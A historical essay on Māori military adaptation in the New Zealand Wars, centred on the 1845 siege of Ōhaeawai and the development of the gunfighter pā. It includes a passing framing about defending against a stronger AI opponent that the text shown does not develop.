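# Māori military adaptation in the New Zealand Wars and what it suggests about defending against AI

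## The wars and the two sides

The New Zealand Wars were a series of campaigns between 1845 and 1872, nearly all of them in the North Island. Britain, its settlers and their young colonial government fought Māori groups that changed from campaign to campaign. Māori are the Polynesian people who had settled the islands some six centuries earlier. Several times, Māori defenders in forts of earth and timber repelled storming parties from one of the best armies in the world. But Māori lost most of the fighting of the 1860s, and much of their land with it. People sometimes remember only the victories. Simons, in *Soldiers, Scouts & Spies*, a military history of the campaigns up to 1864, recalls a radio host declaring that Māori never lost a battle, and replies that they lost many. This history raises the question of why such good defences did not save the defenders, which is also relevant to how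 humans might hold off an AI opponent stronger than themselves.

Māori had no central state. A person belonged to an iwi, or tribe, and within it to a hapū, a smaller kin group that usually fought and decided together. Rangatira, or chiefs, led these groups. They defended pā, which were fortified settlements or forts. *The Musket Wars* (Stockley, 2020) puts the number of traditional pā at more than 5,000. An iwi did not always fight as one. Ngāpuhi, the northern iwi at the centre of the first campaign, had split as recently as 1830, when its northern and southern hapū took up arms against each other after groups of young women exchanged insults.

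### A disputed treaty and five campaigns

On 6 February 1840 about 40 rangatira (chiefs) signed the Treaty of Waitangi with William Hobson, who soon became the first governor, and some 500 more signed over the following months. The English text transferred "sovereignty" to the Crown, while the Māori text gave the Crown kāwanatanga, or governance, and guaranteed the chiefs tino rangatiratanga, the exercise of chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasures. Only 39 rangatira signed the English version, according to National Geographic's *Inside the New Zealand Wars*, and most signatories believed that the Crown would rule the newcomers and leave Māori communities to run themselves.

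Settlers then arrived in large numbers before the question was resolved. By about 1860 they were at least as numerous as Māori, and they wanted land. Māori had almost no voice in the settlers' parliament, because the vote depended on individual ownership and Māori held their land in common. In 1858 several iwi responded by choosing a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, to lead the Kīngitanga, a movement against land sales. Historians have argued over whether the wars were about land or sovereignty. Leask (2025), in *Atlas of the New Zealand Wars*, treats the two as inseparable because whoever decided whether a block could be sold held authority over the people living on it.

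| Campaign | Dates | Place | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern War | March 1845 – January 1846 | Bay of Islands | Hōne Heke and Kawiti, of Ngāpuhi, against imperial troops and the Ngāpuhi followers of Tāmati Wāka Nene | Peace and pardons; historians dispute who won |
| First Taranaki War | March 1860 – March 1861 | New Plymouth and Waitara | Te Ātiawa under Te Rangitāke, with allies from other iwi, against imperial and colonial troops | Ceasefire without a clear winner |
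| Waikato War | July 1863 – April 1864 | South Auckland and the Waikato | Kīngitanga forces against imperial and colonial troops | Decisive Crown victory |
| Tauranga campaign | January – June 1864 | Western Bay of Plenty | Ngāi Te Rangi and allies against imperial troops | British defeat at Gate Pā, then British victory at Te Ranga |
| Later campaigns | Late 1864 – 1872 | Taranaki, Whanganui, the East Coast and inland | Followers of the Pai Mārire religion, then of the leaders Tītokowaru and Te Kooti, against colonial troops, Māori allies and, at first, imperial troops | The government defeated or wore down its opponents |

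The Northern War began over authority more than land. Hobson had moved the capital from the Bay of Islands to Auckland, and the north lost trade and influence as a result. The British flag still flew there, and Heke's party repeatedly cut down its pole. In March 1845 he and Kawiti sacked the town of Kororāreka. The war ended after British troops and Nene's men entered Kawiti's pā at Ruapekapeka in January 1846. George Grey, the new governor, presented that as a triumph, though most of the defenders had already left. NZHistory's *Ruapekapeka* rejects both Grey's version and the later claim of a Māori victory, and cites the historian Matthew Wright's point that Nene and the British could have carried on fighting while Heke and Kawiti could not. That seems a fair test of who was ahead, even if the peace terms do not look like those of a conquest. Smaller conflicts followed around Wellington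 in 1846 and Whanganui in 1847.

War began in Taranaki over a single land purchase. Governor Thomas Gore Browne agreed to buy a block at Waitara, although Te Rangitāke (also known as Wiremu Kīngi) denied the seller's right to sell it, and sent troops to enforce the deal. A year of war left the dispute unresolved, and Browne began to plan an attack on the Kīngitanga itself. Grey took over the plan when he returned for a second term as governor. He tried to extend British courts and officials into the Waikato while building up the means to invade it. On 12 July 1863, troops under Lieutenant General Duncan Cameron crossed the Mangatāwhiri Stream. Pugsley (2026), reviewing Vincent O'Malley's 2024 book *The Invasion of the Waikato* under the same title, describes this as a war that Grey and Cameron deliberately manufactured to break the Kīngitanga and take its land for settlers.

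### What the weapons could do

British infantrymen in 1845 carried smoothbore muskets. The 58th Regiment, which served in New Zealand from that year, had a .75-calibre model that fired a lead ball roughly 19 millimetres across. The ball fitted loosely in the smooth barrel and swerved in flight, so a lone soldier would struggle to hit anything beyond 50 to 100 metres. To reload, he had to pour powder down the muzzle, ram the ball home and prime the lock. According to Stockley, this took the best professionals 15 to 20 seconds and untrained men over a minute. A volley was deadly against people in the open but did little against a fort, because an earth bank stopped the balls and logs of pūriri, a dense native hardwood, were effectively bulletproof.

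Māori fighters used muskets too, and by the 1860s many preferred the double-barrelled shotgun, which they called the tūpara and which was designed for shooting birds. It had no more range than a musket, but it could fire two shots before it had to be reloaded, and according to Te Papa, the national museum, it could fire faster than the British soldier's rifle. Fighters inside a fort could shoot even faster because women and sometimes children sat in the trenches, loading spare guns and passing them up.

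Imperial troops brought the Enfield, a .577-calibre muzzle-loading rifle, to the wars of the 1860s. Spiral grooves in its barrel spun the bullet and kept it straight, so a good shot could hit a man at several hundred metres. But its bullets could not penetrate a bank of earth, and a soldier charging a trench lost most of the advantage of range as he got closer. Few Māori had rifles. *The Armstrong Gun, Part 4*, an article in a series on British artillery in New Zealand, states that the defenders of Gate Pā had none. That may not be true of the whole period. Fitzgerald (2024) describes an Enfield, finer than army issue, dug from a swamp in the lower Waikato, probably near the Kīngitanga rifle pits at Meremere, and concludes that its owner was a person of high standing and wealth.

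Cannon were less effective against forts than expected. Gunners named most of them by the weight of the projectile, so a 32-pounder fired an iron ball of about 15 kilograms. Solid shot did damage only by impact. It could break a post or cut through a rank of men, but it sank into earth banks with little effect, and heavy timber resisted it well. At Ruapekapeka, three naval 32-pounders and various lighter guns took most of a day to open a breach.

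An explosive shell was a hollow iron case with gunpowder inside and a fuze to set it off. A variant, shrapnel, held musket balls and burst in the air above its target. Either could kill men standing in the open. To reach men behind a wall, gunners used the mortar, a short, wide barrel that lobbed shells in a high arc. The small Coehorn mortar, common in New Zealand, fired at a fixed angle of 45 degrees, so the crew adjusted the range, up to about 730 metres, by changing the amount of powder. But a shell that dropped into a pā still had to get through the roof of a rua, a pit that the defenders had covered with beams and earth. *The Armstrong Gun, Part 3* reports that during the fighting at Te Ārei in Taranaki in early 1861, shells from mortars and smoothbore guns dug holes in these roofs that the defenders easily repaired, and fragments rarely got inside.

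The Armstrong 12-pounder that arrived at Te Ārei that March loaded from the rear and had 38 shallow grooves in its barrel. Its long iron projectile was coated in lead, which the explosion forced into the grooves, sealing in the gas and setting the projectile spinning. *The Armstrong Gun, Part 2* reports average errors of 0.8 yards to the side and 23 yards in range at 2,500 yards (about 2,300 metres). It gives average errors of 9.1 and 147 yards for the smoothbore 9-pounder that the Armstrong replaced, at the shorter distance of 1,900 yards. The Armstrong also fired a "segment" shell that broke into about 200 pieces.

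Captain Henry Mercer, who commanded the battery, could at first see nothing to shoot at. Soldiers who knew the ground explained to him how the pits were built, and he worked out that a fuzed shell striking about a metre below the top of the heaped earth would go through and burst inside. He was right, and Hapurona, the Māori commander, later confirmed that the fire had caused many casualties. *Part 3* also calls these shells the ultimate cause of a Māori surrender, which is harder to accept. The guns opened fire on 15 March, as a truce that the Kīngitanga leader Wiremu Tāmihana had requested was running out. The last shots came on 18 March, and in Leask's account neither side won.

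The Navy's 110-pounder Armstrong gun had slightly delayed fuzes, designed to make its shells burst between the decks of ironclad ships. In the soft soil of Gate Pā, the shells buried themselves before they exploded. The 6-pounder did almost no damage to the earthworks at Ōrākau, which the defenders had packed with layers of fern. So the new artillery could kill men under cover, but only when its crews knew where the men were and how their shelter was built.

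Māori had cannon as well. Simons cites a catalogue of 165 that they acquired over the years, mostly old ships' guns. Ammunition was scarce and the carriages were barely mobile, so the defenders left the guns behind when they abandoned a pā.

### Who fought, and under whose orders

Imperial troops were full-time professionals. Men who enlisted generally had few other options (Macdonald 2025, *Garrison World*). Many were young Irishmen and Scots, and some had helped suppress the Indian rebellion of 1857–58 before they came to fight Māori. A general directed the campaign on land. In the Waikato a naval commodore, Sir William Wiseman, commanded the river steamers, including those the colony owned. London kept the large decisions about money and regiments, but distance made supervision nearly impossible. Grey predicted a general war in a despatch he wrote on 30 November 1861. It reached the Colonial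 Office on 19 February 1862, and a reply could take another ten weeks.

The colony raised its own forces alongside the British regiments. Grey called out the citizens of Auckland under the Militia Act at the start of July 1863, and the government recruited more militia in the Australian colonies to hold outposts and guard supply lines. Volunteers formed specialist units such as the Forest Rangers, who hunted raiding parties in the bush. From 1867 the colony followed a policy of self-reliance, and its Armed Constabulary took over most of the fighting as the last British regiments left.

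The basic Māori force was the taua, a war party of kin under its rangatira. Its members fought part-time because they also had to plant and harvest crops and hunt and catch food, so keeping enough of them in the field was a constant worry. Large forces were coalitions of taua, and a wider community supplied them with food, shelter and ammunition. Leaders made many of their decisions in rūnanga, or councils.

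The Crown had Māori allies in every one of the wars, as some rangatira brought their people in on its side. Writers often call these allies kūpapa, a word that many people now use with disdain. They had their own reasons for siding with the Crown. Nene fought Heke in a war that was partly an internal Ngāpuhi affair, and Te Papa mentions old tribal grudges as a motive in the 1860s. Allies also helped in ways other than fighting. Before the invasion of the Waikato, the chief Wiremu Nera agreed to build Grey a road inland from Raglan across tribal land, but opposition from within the Kīngitanga forced him to start it from Crown land instead.

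Historians disagree about how skilled the Kīngitanga's fighters were. O'Malley calls them essentially civilian and untrained, though he allows that some older men had fought in the Musket Wars, the intertribal wars of the early nineteenth century. In his account they had no officers, no disciplinary code and no central command, and "no one gave orders"; councils might meet in the middle of a battle to decide what to do next. Pugsley, a historian with a military background, thinks this does the rangatira a great disservice. He argues that iwi had spent thirty to forty years learning to fight with muskets and to fortify against them, and that many of the chiefs who had earned their reputations in those years were still active in 1863.

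O'Malley and Pugsley are partly talking about different things, since O'Malley describes institutions and Pugsley describes experience. The dates give O'Malley some support. A man who was twenty in 1830 was fifty-three when Cameron crossed the Mangatāwhiri, so most of the younger fighters can have known the Musket Wars only from their elders. But some had fought in Taranaki two years before, and the preparations for the Waikato War suggest that someone was directing them. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Waikato War Northern Battlefield Tour* (2025), a set of teaching notes, records that the Kīngitanga spent at least 18 months preparing. Its people planted food close to the expected front and had finished the defensive lines at Meremere and Rangiriri by mid-May 1863, two months before the invasion. The notes also quote a veteran who remembered the "War Councillors" telling the men not to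 waste effort picking off stragglers. None of this amounts to drill, and O'Malley may well be right that no formal chain of command existed, but "untrained" still seems the wrong word, and "no one gave orders" goes too far.

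## How the fort at Ōhaeawai withstood bombardment and assault

Ōhaeawai lay about 15 miles (24 kilometres) by road from the British landing place in the Bay of Islands. The pā belonged to Pene Taui, a rangatira of Ngāti Rangi. Kawiti wanted to fight the next battle on his own land, but Taui insisted on fighting at Ōhaeawai. Tawai Kawiti (1956), who retold the story in the magazine *Te Ao Hou*, records the protest that settled the matter: "What is this thing dragged over my head?" So Kawiti went to Ōhaeawai and fortified it for a siege. Heke missed the battle because he was recovering from a wound, though British officers still called the place Heke's pā.

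The University of Waikato's *Battle of Ōhaeawai* calls the fort the prototype of the "modern pā", the historian James Belich's term for a fort that could resist artillery. The broader term "gunfighter pā" covers any pā that Māori built for fighting with and against firearms. The layout of the Ōhaeawai fort is fairly well known because British surveyors measured it afterwards. According to Leask, army headquarters and the Royal Engineers in Britain badly wanted to know what their troops had faced.

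### From the outer fence to the bunkers

The fort measured about 90 yards by 50 (82 by 46 metres) and stood in a level clearing with a wooded ravine on either side. Captain Collinson of the Royal Engineers gave these figures in his review of the campaign in *Papers on Subjects Connected with the Duties of the Corps* (1853).

An attacker first met the pekerangi, a light outer fence 10 to 15 feet high. The builders padded it with green harakeke, or New Zealand flax, which has long, very tough leaves. Captain William Marlow, the engineer with the British force, recorded a screen 4 to 6 inches thick that ended about 18 inches above the ground. A musket ball lost its speed in the leaves and dropped. Against cannon, the flax helped mainly by blocking the gunners' view. A 32-pounder ball weighed more than 400 times as much as a musket ball, and a few inches of leaves can have taken very little of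 its force. James Cowan, who interviewed survivors and published the standard early history of the wars, wrote in a caption in *The Maori: Yesterday and To-day* that the flax deadened artillery balls as well, but this is hard to believe of the heavier guns.

A much stronger fence of puriri logs stood about three feet behind the pekerangi, so an attacker who tore a hole in the first fence met the second almost at once. Accounts differ on the number of rows. Collinson counts three, and puts the thickest trunks, 9 to 20 inches across and 15 feet high, in the innermost. In Cowan's *The New Zealand Wars* (1922), the third row is only about 10 feet high and runs along part of the front. It stands behind the defenders' trench, with the dug earth heaped against its outer side. Cowan's arrangement fits better with the report of the British commander, Colonel Henry Despard, who described defenders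 firing from directly behind the fence that his men could not break. Cannonballs could damage the logs, but according to NZHistory puriri did not splinter easily, so a hit from a light gun left the fence standing.

The trench was 5 to 6 feet deep and 4 or 5 feet wide, with a firing step cut into its side. A man stood on the floor to load, with his head below ground, then stepped up and fired through a gap at ground level, under the hanging flax. He could rest his gun on the earth as he aimed, which, according to NZHistory, made his shooting more accurate. An attacker could see only the muzzle and perhaps part of his face. To hit him, a musket ball had to pass through a gap a few inches high, and a cannonball that came in above the gap flew over his head.

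The diggers left a traverse, a bank of earth across the trench, about every two yards, with a passage beside it wide enough for one man. Traverses stop enfilade, which is fire along the length of a trench. A ball that entered one bay hit the next bank, and a shell that burst there could hurt only the people in that bay. Rihara Kou of Kaikohe, who was in the fort as a boy of about twelve, told Cowan that the defenders could travel right round the pā in the trench. They needed to move around because the perimeter of about 280 yards had roughly 140 bays, and the garrison may have had only 100 fighters on the day of the assault, too few to put one in each. The trench let them gather under cover at whichever corner the British attacked.

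On each side of the fort, a square section of the fence projected from the main line. Defenders behind a straight wall cannot easily shoot at someone pressed against its foot, but from a projection they could fire along the face of the fence and into the side of a storming party. The defenders also mounted four old ships' guns, two of them 9-pounders, there and elsewhere on the perimeter. Collinson says they never used these guns and did not know how. Cowan, in *The Storming Party at Ohaeawai*, writes that they fired one loaded with a long iron bullock chain, which killed or wounded several men. Even if he is right, the guns did far less damage than the muskets.

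Passages led back from the trench to the middle of the fort, where the garrison lived in covered pits called rua. Mortars in the 1860s would also struggle to break these pits open. Cowan says they were usually 6 feet deep, and the largest were about 30 feet long and 20 wide. According to the University of Waikato's account, each sheltered 15 to 20 people under logs, stones and matted flax. A solid ball on a flat path passed over a rua or buried itself in the heaped earth. Only a steeply falling shell could threaten the people inside, and Despard had hardly any means of firing one. The rua also kept people dry and rested in midwinter, while the British slept in leaking tents.

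### Eight days of gunfire

Despard had reached New Zealand at the start of June. Te Ara, the national encyclopedia, records that he had fought in several campaigns in India, but these were between 1808 and 1818. He brought 615 men, Māori allies under Tāmati Wāka Nene and four light guns to Ōhaeawai. The guns were 6-pounders and 12-pounder carronades (short, low-powered naval guns). He had found only three drays and two carts for the march inland, so he left half his ammunition behind.

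The British guns opened fire on 24 June and did almost no damage. Despard moved them closer, until one battery was within 100 yards of the fence, with the same result. The carriages were so poor that the guns often overturned when they fired, and at the shorter ranges the defenders could shoot at the crews, who had to pull back. The garrison repaired the day's damage at night. It could do this because the British never surrounded the fort, and people went back and forth to Kaikohe, five or six miles away, throughout the siege.

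A sergeant of the 58th Regiment remembered that artillerymen filled empty shell cases that week with a "poisonous substance" they hoped would stupefy the garrison. The shells had no effect. Cowan assumes that mortars fired them, but Collinson lists no mortars among the guns that Despard took to Ōhaeawai and first mentions their arrival in October. The sergeant may have confused two sieges, or the shells may have come from the carronades.

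Despard then asked the navy for help, and sailors and bullocks hauled a 32-pounder up from HMS *Hazard*. It opened fire from the lower slope of Puketapu, a hill beside the fort, at about ten o'clock on 1 July. The single gun had only 26 balls, about 380 kilograms of iron in all, and fired at an angle to the fence. Even the three 32-pounders later used at Ruapekapeka needed most of a day to make a breach.

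While everyone was watching where the shot landed, a party from the fort came through the forest behind the hill, drove off Nene's people and a small British guard, and carried away a British flag. Major Cyprian Bridge led men of the 58th up the slope and retook the hill, losing one man. The defenders hoisted the captured flag inside the pā, beneath their own. Despard ordered an assault for that afternoon.

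Cowan attributes the decision to Despard's fury at the sight of the flag, while according to the University of Waikato's summary, he read the raid as an act of desperation. Despard himself gave nearly the opposite explanation. In his account of the campaign, published the next year and quoted by Collinson, he wrote that the boldness of the raid had convinced him that the enemy was gaining confidence, and that he feared a night attack on his supply line. He had an interest in sounding rational, and anger may well have played a part. But his fear was reasonable, because his food and ammunition came up every two or three days on a handful of drays, and if he lost the drays he would have to retreat.

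The flax hid the inner fence from Despard, as NZHistory emphasises, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because people in his own camp told him what was behind it. Marlow did not think the 32-pounder had made a practicable breach, a gap that troops could get through. Lieutenant George Phillpotts of the *Hazard* protested. Nene went to see Despard with two settlers, Frederick Maning and John Webster, who both knew how such forts were built. Maning told him that an attack without a breach would fail and cost many lives. By Webster's account, Despard asked what civilians knew of the matter, and Nene remarked in Māori that Despard was a very stupid person. Despard demanded a translation and got one. Nene also offered to make a feint against the rear of the fort, but Despard refused.

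Despard did not believe that he had a breach. In his dispatch in the New Zealand Government Gazette's *Military Action Report*, dated 2 July, he said he had expected the last of the shot to loosen the timbers enough for men with axes and ropes to break through. He was relying on a guess about the strength of a fence he had barely seen.

### The assault of 1 July

Under Despard's written orders, two sergeants and 20 volunteers would go first, in silence. Major Macpherson would follow with 80 grenadiers, a few sailors and 30 militia pioneers carrying axes, ropes and ladders, and then Bridge with another 100 men. Lieutenant Colonel Hulme would wait in support with 100 more and rush in once the others had made an entrance. Without Hulme's party, the force comes to 232 men plus the sailors and officers, which agrees with the usual figure of about 250. Collinson gives only about 200, but the orders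 are better evidence because they date from the day of the assault.

The British attacked the north-west corner, where a fold in the ground sheltered them until they were between 60 and 100 yards from the fence. William Free, then a corporal under Bridge, described the charge to Cowan in 1919. The men formed up in four ranks, elbow to elbow, with 23 inches between ranks. They went up the slope at a steady double until they were about fifty paces away, then cheered and ran. The defenders fired from the foot of the fence and from loopholes higher up, but Free could not see any of them. The pioneers had left the axes behind. Someone leaned one ladder against the pekerangi, the outer fence, but hardly anyone tried to climb it. Soldiers pulled at the posts with their hands and stabbed between them with bayonets, while the sailors hacked at the lashings with cutlasses and Phillpotts died climbing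 the pekerangi.

The stormers opened part of the outer fence. Collinson had heard that some got through, and that the defenders stopped firing in alarm until they saw that the inner fence was holding. Then a bugle sounded the retreat. Free picked up a wounded man, who was shot dead while Free was carrying him, and then carried another to safety. He thought he had spent about two and a half minutes at the fence, and five to seven minutes in all between the order to charge and his return to the hollow. He was recalling these times seventy-four years later, so they may be inaccurate, but his distances match those in Despard's dispatch.

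Published totals for the British loss range from 33 to 47 killed and from 66 to 73 wounded. Despard's first return, which covers 30 June and 1 July, gives 36 killed and 71 wounded, and lists four more privates as "since dead". A corrected list by name, printed later that month, gives about 40 killed and one militiaman who had died since. Lieutenant Beatty, who led the volunteers, also died of his wounds. The best-supported figures are therefore 40 or slightly more dead and about 70 wounded. Much of the disagreement is probably because writers stopped counting at different times. Despard wrote that a third of the men engaged had fallen, which is correct if Hulme's supports are included. Of the about 250 men who made the charge, more than two in five were killed or wounded.

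The size of the garrison is less certain. The British thought they faced about 250 people. Māori told Cowan that no more than 100 were in the pā when the assault came, and David Gaimster of Auckland Museum gives the same limit. Both numbers could be right, since fighters came and went and some had left to guard Heke. For the afternoon of 1 July, 100 seems the better figure because it comes from people who were inside. Estimates of the garrison's losses are around ten killed and wounded.

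### Why the charge failed

Free's account makes it possible to estimate how long and where the British were under fire. The speeds in this table are assumptions for men carrying full packs up a slope, and the time at the fence is Free's estimate.

| Stage | Distance | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady double from the hollow | 53 m | 2.3 m per second | 23 seconds |
| Final rush | 38 m | 4 m per second | 10 seconds |
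| At the fence | none | none | 150 seconds |
| Return to the hollow | 91 m | 1 to 3 m per second | 30 to 90 seconds |

The total is between three and a half and four and a half minutes, slightly less than Free remembered. The defenders held their fire until the attackers were close, at fifty paces by Free's account and 20 metres by the University of Waikato's. The approach therefore exposed the British to fire for only five to ten seconds, too short a time for anyone to reload a muzzle-loader. If the stormers could have run straight into the trench, they would have met one shot from each barrel and then outnumbered the garrison by more than two to one in a bayonet fight. Instead, the fences kept them under fire at a range of a few feet for two and a half minutes.

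Suppose 50 defenders could aim at the corner and each took 30 seconds to reload, somewhat slower than a professional soldier. Each would have fired about six times while the British were at the fence, counting the shot already loaded, for a total of about 300. If all 100 defenders could fire and each reloaded in 20 seconds, the total would be about 850. The British had roughly 110 men hit, or one for every three to eight shots. The defenders would not have needed special marksmanship to do this against a dense crowd at that distance. They may have fired more shots than this, since many Māori in this war had double-barrelled guns and others in the trench could load for those firing.

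Attacking the north-west corner made things worse for the assault party. According to Cowan, projections with loopholes covered it from both flanks. These removed the usual advantage of attacking a corner, where few defenders can fire straight out from the point because those on its two sides face different directions. The men at the fence took fire from the front and both sides. They stood shoulder to shoulder, so a ball that came along the line and missed one man was likely to hit the next. Their return fire had almost no effect because the bullets went into flax, logs and earth.

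Despard named the missing axes, ropes and ladders as the main cause of the failure. Collinson agrees only that they "might have been of some use", and even that may be generous. A strong man would have needed perhaps five minutes to chop through a foot of dense hardwood. The attackers had to cut several trunks before men could pass in any number, and there was little room for axemen to work side by side. At the rate the British were falling, all 250 would have been hit within about six minutes. Ropes might have worked faster on the light outer fence, the pekerangi, than on logs sunk deep in the ground. A man who crossed the pekerangi by ladder would still have had the main fence in front of him. The tools could perhaps have got a few soldiers inside, where they would have had to fight in a trench that let only one man at a time pass from bay to bay.

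Collinson thought that four or five 50-pound bags of gunpowder, laid against the fence just before daylight, would have opened any pā that the British had attacked. He admitted that placing them would be dangerous, though no more so than the assault had been. His suggestion points to the plan's real weakness, which was that it sent men to do what only explosives or many more heavy shot could do. The *New-Zealander*, an Auckland newspaper, came close to making the same criticism within two weeks of the assault. Its 12 July report praised the troops' valour and left military men to decide whether attacking "before more destructive breaching" had been good generalship.

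Some British officers refused to believe that Māori could have built such a fort without outside help, according to Meeting Place's *Remembering the Northern War* (2017). But the surviving descriptions include nothing that would have required a foreign engineer, and the defenders had decades of experience with muskets and palisades.

### The dispute over who won

After the repulse Despard had no ammunition for the heavy gun, and for a week the British did very little. He thought about retreating, but Nene's people objected strongly because that would have left them to face a victorious enemy alone. More shot arrived on 9 July and the gun resumed firing, into the interior of the fort instead of at the fence. On the night of 10 July the defenders slipped away. Despard learned of it at about midnight and decided that pursuit through thick forest was useless. At three in the morning he wrote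 to the governor that the pā was his, and that the enemy had left "fearing to stand another assault".

In Belich's account, Kawiti abandoned a fort that had already served its purpose. Matthew Wright argues instead that Despard learned from his mistake, relied on bombardment and had the defenders "blown out of the pa". Hilliard compares the two accounts in *Wrighting it*, a review of Wright's book *Two Peoples, One Land*. He notes that Wright's evidence includes a speech in which Kawiti supposedly admitted as much. Hilliard would not want to rely on the speech, which comes from Cowan's history, published more than 75 years after the battle.

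Wright has better evidence than the speech. The timing supports him, since the garrison stayed through a quiet week and left within two days of the gun's return. Despard had in fact changed his method. The British also found a large stock of food in the fort, along with the four guns. Collinson thought that Māori looked to food first in a campaign and that they often retreated because it ran short. So hunger did not drive these defenders out, and if they had left at leisure, they would probably have taken more of their supplies.

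But it is not obvious how the bombardment could have forced the garrison out. The gun was firing solid balls on a fairly flat path at people who lived six feet underground. Cowan's informants remembered few casualties from plunging fire, even when guns stood on the hill. The garrison had already endured eight days of shelling and an assault. Leaving food and cannon behind is consistent with a planned withdrawal, since sacks of potatoes and iron guns are hard to carry through a forest in the dark.

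There are signs that the defenders had planned to abandon the pā. The University of Waikato's summary states that Despard's allies told him Kawiti intended to leave, and that he ordered the shelling of 10 July for that reason. If so, the decision to leave came before the bombardment that supposedly caused it. However, the summary does not cite a witness, and Despard's dispatch does not mention the warning. Gaimster writes that Kawiti had begun work on Ruapekapeka while the fighting at Ōhaeawai continued. Collinson, who had no wish to flatter the defenders, thought that losing a fighting pā was only "a small shame" to Māori. They built it quickly for one battle, perhaps on someone else's land, and judged the result by how many people were killed or captured. He expected them to leave any fort once the British had breached it and move to another about ten miles away, but at Ōhaeawai they left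 before there was a breach.

Belich's version fits this evidence better, though Wright is partly right about the renewed fire. It probably affected when Kawiti left, since he had good reason not to wait for a second, better-prepared attack, but did not force him out. Despard's force suffered about 110 casualties and captured and destroyed an empty fort, while nearly all the people he had come to defeat escaped. He wanted to follow up at once and sent 200 men and two guns against another pā nearby, but its occupants left before the column arrived. Governor Robert FitzRoy then halted the offensive and tried to negotiate.

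## How the design developed from musket warfare to Ruapekapeka

Māori had been building fortified pā for about three centuries before anyone in New Zealand owned a gun. Builders usually chose a hill or headland, cut its slopes into terraces, and added ditches, banks and rows of palisades. Defenders stood on raised stages above the fence and struck down at anyone who tried to climb it. Many pā also protected food, with pits for storing kūmara, the sweet potato that a community had to keep through the winter. Attackers tried to surprise the defenders at night or starve them out. They also used the rou, a short piece of strong wood on a long rope, which they slipped over the palisade so that a team of men could pull the fence down.

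These defences worked because the defenders stood higher than the attackers and out of their reach. But an attacker with a musket could easily hit a man on a fighting stage from 50 metres away, and the defender had no weapon that could reach him. People behind the fence were not much safer, since a musket ball could pass between the posts. The archaeologist Simon Holdaway, interviewed by the Taranaki museum Puke Ariki, describes the first musket attacks on palisaded pā as extremely one-sided.

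### The Musket Wars

Muskets took some years to become an advantage. When Ngāpuhi first took them into battle, around 1807, Ngāti Whātua fighters with clubs overwhelmed them. The early trade guns were unreliable and slow to reload. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997), a thesis on how Māori took up European weapons, adds that traders had a reason to sell bad guns, because buyers would soon return for replacements.

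Ngāpuhi still bought muskets in large numbers. Europeans aboard HMS *Dromedary* estimated that the iwi had 500 in the Bay of Islands in 1820. By 1826 the missionary Richard Davis thought there were many thousands there and at the River Thames, farther south. The leader Hongi Hika acquired 300 in 1821 and took huge armies against iwi from Auckland to Rotorua. According to NZHistory, his opponents retreated into their strongest pā and he crushed them there, though Ngāpuhi also suffered heavy casualties. The war parties carried surplus potatoes as food, and the historians Angela Ballara and James Belich both think potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did.

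Iwi in the path of these armies tried diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and flight, as Watters recounts in *Musket wars*. They also bought guns. Crosby (2010), in *Ron Crosby*, an excerpt from his writing on the wars, says that in 1818 small Ngāpuhi forces could campaign across the North Island with impunity. By 1826 they were meeting enemies as well armed as themselves, and they won rarely and with heavy losses. Crosby considers the spread of muskets the main reason the wars stopped, though he thinks Christianity, disease, the arrival of settlers and the Treaty of Waitangi also contributed.

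Many people died, but historians disagree on how many. Bentley estimates that some 20,000 died in the 1820s and 1830s, which would be about one in five of a Māori population of perhaps 100,000. Some early writers claimed 60,000 to 80,000. Ballara rejects these totals in her book *Taua*, and Rawiri Taonui summarises her evidence in his review of it for New Zealand Books. At Kaiapoi in the South Island, chroniclers reported more than 1,400 deaths when there were 300 to 500, and at Te Tōtara in Hauraki they reported 1,000 when there were 60. Ballara also points out that empty land did not always mean that the people had died, since they often left a district during a war and came back afterwards.

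Ballara and Crosby disagree about causes too. Crosby describes a new kind of war, with campaigns of twelve to eighteen months and as many as ten major expeditions in a summer. Ballara sees the usual quarrels, fought according to custom, and thinks most of them would have led to war without muskets. Taonui greatly prefers Ballara's scholarship, and had earlier criticised Crosby's book on the wars for repeating European writers uncritically. But he suspects she underrates the effect of a new weapon when only one side has it. The chronology supports him, because Ngāpuhi stopped winning easily just as their enemies obtained muskets. Ballara does accept that muskets changed how people attacked and defended, which is the point relevant to forts.

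### How defenders moved below ground

Once both sides had muskets, defenders were safest below ground. Firing trenches, loopholes, flanking projections and light outer fences all helped against other Māori with guns. Bentley finds all of these, along with protective banks of earth, in Bay of Islands pā by the 1830s.

Several visitors described such places years before the Northern War. In 1834 William Wade saw a pā at Mawe, near Waimate, with a thick wall of loose stones, bastion-like projections and ports for muskets. Two years later the crew of the French frigate *Venus* visited one at Kawakawa, close to Kawiti's home. It had covered trenches and a stockade reinforced to about a metre above the ground. The missionary William Yate described the pekerangi and thought it was meant to delay attackers and shield the defenders, as it later did at Ōhaeawai.

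Two later writers, Gudgeon and Elsdon Best, thought Māori had adopted the pekerangi, a light fence, because cannonballs knocked deadly splinters out of heavy ones. This can't be the main reason, because the builders at Ōhaeawai put a wall of thick logs just behind the pekerangi.

Cannon played some part in the change. Bentley counts about 70 ship's guns held by 34 chiefs by 1840, and argues that they did as much as muskets to produce the gunfighter pā. His best example is the siege of Ōtūmoetai, at Tauranga, in 1832. The Ngāpuhi chief Tītore brought carronades there by sea, but they were too weak and inaccurate to do much from a distance, and if the crews moved closer the defenders could shoot them. Another chief, Moka, nearly lost two guns when the garrison rushed out. Kawiti saw these guns in action, and presumably learned how little light cannon could do against people who stayed under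 cover, and how exposed the gunners were.

However, Bentley also records that most of these guns belonged to defenders, who mounted them in their own pā. Attackers seldom brought cannon, so most of the digging was probably a response to muskets. At Ngāmotu in Taranaki, also in 1832, the besiegers dug too. Some 1,600 Waikato fighters under Te Wherowhero, the future Māori king, attacked about 250 Te Ātiawa and eleven Europeans, who had three ship's guns and a swivel gun. The Waikato men dug trenches close to the palisade, where the cannon could not hit them. About 350 of them died, mostly when they left cover for their final assaults. Māori therefore knew about attackers' trenches and the danger of charging across open ground thirteen years before British troops learned that danger at Ōhaeawai.

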